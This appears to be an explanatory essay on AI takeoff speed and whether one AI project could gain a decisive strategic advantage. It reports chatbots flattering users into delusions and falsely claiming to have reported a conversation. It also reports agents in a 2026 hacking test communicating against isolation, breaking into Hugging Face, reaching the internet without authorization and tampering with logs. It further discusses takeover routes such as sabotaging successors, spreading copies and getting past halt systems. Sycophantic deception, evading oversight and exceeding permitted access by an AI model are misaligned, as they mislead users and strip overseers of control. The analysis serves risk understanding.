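A computer that simulates a hurricane uses electricity, gives off heat and produces a forecast, but it doesn't produce wind. A simulation changes the outside world only through the machine that runs it and the people or devices that act on its results. If a computer simulated a person in enough detail, the simulated person might really have feelings, which would matter a great deal morally, but the simulation would still change the outside world only in these ways.

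Moravec made a stronger claim in 1998, that a possible world is exactly as real as its conscious observers think it is. In his view, any kind of mechanism can run the simulation, and simulated people live their lives whether or not outsiders see them. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes the idea further. Its characters start a simulated universe that continues after they switch off the computer.

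This idea can't be tested, because no observation would show that the simulated world still existed after the computer was switched off. If a world can exist without a computer to run it, it existed before the simulation started, and the AI didn't create it. If it needs a computer, the usual limits on energy, heat and speed apply. Either way, the simulation doesn't transform the world that the computer is in.

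### When chatbots told people they had done it

Since 2025, some people have come away from long conversations with chatbots believing that they had made a discovery of this kind. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* documented one case in detail in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, had asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks, it told him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet and make levitation machines possible.

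Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the ideas were real. Each time it assured him that they were. He finally described them to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real close to zero. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, noticed that it mixed the exact mathematical meanings of terms with their looser everyday ones. ChatGPT also claimed that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found that the chatbot had no way to do this.

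Hill also reported the case of a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the simulation argument during a difficult time in his life. Its replies described him as one of a few people placed in a false world to wake it from within, and included dangerous advice about his medication. When he challenged it, ChatGPT generated a confession that it had manipulated him, and then a new mission for him to expose what it had done. The confession was no better evidence than the original story, because the same system had produced both by continuing the conversation.

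Other users believed that the chatbot had awakened. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, described many chatbot personas that wrote about "recursion" and "the spiral" and encouraged their users to spread the message. A chatbot rereads its own earlier replies each time it answers, so a theme can build on itself until it takes over the conversation. This is not recursive self-improvement, because a chat doesn't change the billions of numbers inside the model, which millions of other people are also using. A new conversation, with the memory feature off and none of the old text pasted in, starts from the same model as before.

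None of this settles whether an AI could ever be conscious. A mathematical idea also isn't worthless just because it came from a chatbot, since AI systems have now solved famous problems. But those solutions came with proofs or counterexamples that other people could check step by step, and Brooks's chatbot never gave him either.

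## Could one system get beyond anyone's power to stop it?

A hard takeoff also requires that nobody halts it. People who expect this usually argue that the leading AI project would get so far ahead that rivals and governments could no longer stop it. Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace's guide to his chapter on the subject, defines it as enough of an advantage in technology and other things for "complete world domination". The advantage could belong to the AI itself or to whoever controls it. A winner that used it to put the whole world under one decision-maker would create what Bostrom called a singleton.

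### What a six-month lead is worth

Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff would give the leading project its advantage over rivals. Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, but if it lasts a week, a project with a lead of a few months finishes before the next one starts. Even when two takeoffs overlap, the leader may already be improving rapidly while the follower is still improving slowly.

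The table assumes that one company repeats the leading company's progress exactly, six months later. It uses the growth rates from the calculation in which progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months.

| Stage | The gap in progress at today's pace | Leader's software compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 months | 2.5 times as efficient |
| Leader has just reached ten times today's pace | 2 years | 50 times |
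| Both have kept up that pace for six months or more | 5 years | 10,000 times |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but those six months represent more progress each time. Efficient software isn't the same as power over the world, though, and physical limits might stop the growth before it reaches the level in the last row.

The delay could also shrink, because the follower would have AI to help it copy the leader. Bostrom thought that even a rival watching closely might need months to change its approach. One member of the reading group objected that a rival with the leader's code could just run it. Another answered that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, and might have the wrong computers for the code.

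In a reply written for the guide, Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world combined, and usually earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are already investing a larger share of the US economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did combined, so the gain needed is smaller than it was in 2014.

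A commenter replied that an AI could steal wealth instead of earning it, or could try to overpower only the world's armies. Christiano thought it more likely that a government would seize a dominant company's assets. But he acknowledged that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without any sudden jump. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that within months he had found an important flaw in one of his key arguments.

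### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether there would be a single winner. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to get far ahead of everyone else. Their posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

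The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the public its first look at a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, but it didn't become radically more productive, even at making tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

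Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the tools left the team's brains as they were. Writing and science had also changed what people thought about while leaving their brains much the same. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself would improve the part that makes the improvements. He thought a better precedent was the rise of humans, whose brains are only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Hanson replied that an AI able to rewrite itself wouldn't necessarily know how to do it well, and that one comparison of brain sizes couldn't rule out diminishing returns.

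They also disagreed about whether improvements would spread. Hanson listed conditions that narrow a winner's lead, such as leaks, shared technical standards, and suppliers who profit when their customers succeed. He saw the arrival of humans, farming and industry as three great jumps in the growth of human capability. The earliest life seems to have wiped out every rival form, but farming and industry gave their winners a much smaller advantage, which he thought was mainly because information leaked more easily. He therefore expected the next jump to be sudden but worldwide.

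Yudkowsky expected AI systems with different designs to have great difficulty trading knowledge. Each would store what it knew in its own internal form, and a change to one program's code would be hard to transfer to a program with different code. In 2008, programmers could buy data for a new AI, but almost never ready-made knowledge. Improvements would therefore stay inside the system that made them and compound there. Even if AIs learned to trade improvements, nobody could install those improvements in a human brain, so humanity would be "like a country that no one can invest in". This is an important reply to Hanson because growth shared among many AIs could still leave people powerless.

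Yudkowsky then described three possible situations:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody can dominate, even if nobody shares technology.
- Progress is steeper, so one group can pull ahead if the others don't share, but sharing prevents it.
- Progress contains cliffs. Even if everyone has shared everything so far, the next discovery gives one group the option of taking over.

Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in the third group. He argued that an AI with no concern for people would take over, because it might gain 1,000 units of whatever it valued by doing so and only 10 by trading. Hanson objected that almost any technology can look like a winner-take-all race if people expect others to treat it as one, and that such talk could start a conflict. He wanted a much stronger argument that AI was different from every earlier technology. He compared Yudkowsky's forecast to a start-up's business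 plan, with slow early growth followed by a steep rise. Yudkowsky replied that such plans sometimes come true, as they did for Microsoft and Google.

### When going it alone is slower

Even a powerful self-improvement loop produces a single winner only if it is the fastest route to progress. Suppose an AI's ability is the square root of the product of its hardware and software, and two systems start with 1 of each. One works alone and makes its software 100 times better, which raises its ability tenfold. The other spends part of its time earning money to buy chips. It improves its software only 20-fold but gets 20 times the hardware, which raises its ability 20-fold. The second system ends up twice as capable as the first, but its progress depends on the chipmakers and customers it trades with.

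AI companies are traders of this kind, since they sell access to their models and need the revenue to pay for chips. But a company can buy chips without sharing its algorithms. It can also sell one model and keep a better one for its own research, and Anthropic already limits how much its public models help with frontier AI research. Yudkowsky described this approach in 2008 as a project that watches open progress while building up private advantages. Trade therefore makes a lone winner less likely only if companies trade their most valuable improvements or fail to keep them secret.

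### Who has been right so far?

The leading companies are close together. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Three weeks earlier, another Google model had held first place. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed models by only four months, according to a May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues.

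AI development looks more like what Hanson expected than what Yudkowsky expected. AI companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees. A company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation, even if the two models have different designs. Yudkowsky did not foresee this way of transferring abilities between AI systems.

Yudkowsky also said in advance what would count against his view. He thought it unlikely that an AI would use huge amounts of hardware, do many tasks well but not be able to handle its own redesign, and rise fairly smoothly to average human ability because researchers kept pushing it. He wrote that this would be "a hit against me to some degree", and language models developed in much this way.

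Hanson's more specific predictions have also done badly. He expected simulated human brains to arrive before other human-level AI, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out. Yudkowsky was right to doubt that human-like skill would come from combining many narrow systems, because one language model can now do many kinds of work.

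However, the record covers a period when people still direct the research, and Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about what happens once they no longer do. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. A four-month gap is reassuring at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, the same gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### What a runaway system would still need

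An AI that had outgrown its developers would still run on physical machines. It would need chips from a long supply chain, steady electricity, money to pay for both, and people to replace broken parts. Each of these gives someone a way to stop it, if they notice the problem and are willing to act. According to KatjaGrace's summary, Bostrom thought authorities could monitor a very large project fairly easily but might miss a small one that was secret from the start.

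An AI could find it easier to get help from people than to get chips. The reading group discussed how a few hundred Spaniards had overthrown the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. Critics said the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. It might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge afterward.

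Luuk used simulations to test how much required approvals would slow down a very capable agent. In a purely digital setting, an agent with intelligence 0.9 finished 8.6 times as fast as one with intelligence 0.1. When ten steps needed slow outside approval, the advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents spent much of their time waiting. The simulated agents couldn't bypass the approvals, but a real one might. Luuk also warns of a "disaster waiting to happen", in which a system capable of catastrophe already exists and only a narrow authorization barrier protects it, so an AI that got past the barrier wouldn't have to invent anything.

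### OpenAI's pauses

People can still stop the development of the most advanced models. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts, on August 18, 2026. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

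*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes what the company has changed since then. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for any takeoff that lasts days, but the count starts when someone gives the order, and noticing that something is wrong may take much longer. The system also can't halt a copy that has reached someone else's computers. If progress accelerated, pausing would also put a company further behind its rivals. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days. At ten times today's pace, a rival that kept working for those 11 days would make as much progress as it now makes in more than three months, so a company in a close race would have a strong reason not to stop.

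### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they communicated on their own message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Chan and colleagues add that the agents got onto the internet without authorization and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

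The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored, and METR did not find that they aimed to take over anything. Still, the incident is strong evidence that a limit can fail even when a company built it deliberately, and that many copies of an AI can cooperate when their developer expects them to work separately.

There have been other cases of AI systems going beyond what people wanted. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

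METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) helps explain why such behavior hasn't led to a catastrophe. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm in July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

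This is reassuring about AI in July 2026 but not about a takeoff. If the main protection is that the models' abilities are weak, it disappears as the models improve, and it would disappear fastest in an intelligence explosion.

### A sudden takeover or a slow loss of control?

The 2026 incidents are only weak evidence for a sudden takeover. To take over suddenly, a system would have to keep itself running against determined opposition, get more chips and money, and overpower governments, all within days or months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did none of these things, and OpenAI was still able to pause its models afterward.

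The incidents are more relevant to a slower loss of control. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI does more of the research, people may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. A misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successors, or copies could form hard-to-remove networks outside their developers' computers. None of this requires one system to outthink everyone else overnight. A company might still have a working off switch years later but be unable to tell when to use it, or have become too dependent on its AI to want to.

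The people who control an AI could also escape the usual checks. Chan and colleagues argue that companies, courts and governments can restrain one another only while none of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". An intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. A government that automated its work would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares superintelligence to the first nuclear weapons. The country that gets it first has a strong incentive to use it, and its rivals have a strong incentive to attack before that happens. But the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, so a country with a decisive advantage won't necessarily take over the world.

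Some developments could make either outcome less likely. AI can help with safety research, and the spread of similar systems to many companies and countries could keep any one of them from dominating. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs at data centers, but they warn that a government could abuse this power to slow every company except one it favors.

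They think these preparations can't wait, because once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Laws, institutions and physical safeguards can take years to set up. If a safeguard takes two years and progress becomes ten times faster 17 months after AI takes over all AI research, work on the safeguard has to begin at least seven months before AI takes over the research to be finished before the speedup.
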